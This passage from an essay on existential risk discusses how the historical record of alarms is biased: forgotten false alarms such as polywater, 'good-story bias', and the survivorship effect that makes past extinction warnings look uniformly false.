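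Fears that vanished early are also hard to find. In the 1960s Soviet chemists thought they had discovered a new form of water, later called polywater. In 1969 an American scientist warned in *Nature* that it might turn the oceans into polywater if it escaped, and called it the most dangerous material on Earth. Within a few years chemists had traced its odd properties to impurities. Nobody founded an institute on polywater risk, so a historian who searched for past alarms by looking for organisations would miss it. There may be many more such false alarms, and leaving them out makes past warnings look more accurate than they were.

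A history of public alarms may also leave out serious dangers that engineers noticed and quietly removed. It is further distorted by what Bostrom calls "good-story bias", the tendency to find an exciting disaster easier to believe in than a dull one. This bias is probably why history books mention grey goo but not a faulty valve.

The historical record of extinction warnings is biased in a way that better archives could not fix, because nobody survives to record a correct warning that went unheeded. Suppose the inhabitants of a thousand planets each receive one warning of extinction, a tenth of the warnings are correct, and nobody acts on them. The inhabitants of a hundred planets die out. On the other nine hundred, historians can truthfully write that every warning of extinction so far has been false. They would write the same if all thousand warnings had been false, so "people have always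 predicted the end of the world and it has never come" is much weaker evidence than it sounds.

This means that estimates have to rest on evidence that would exist whether or not humanity had been lucky, though it doesn't show that the risk is high or give a reason to believe any particular prediction of disaster. Near misses and disasters that fall short of extinction leave survivors to count them. The record for asteroids is even better, because the same population of rocks has hit both the Earth and the Moon, and the Moon's craters can still be counted.
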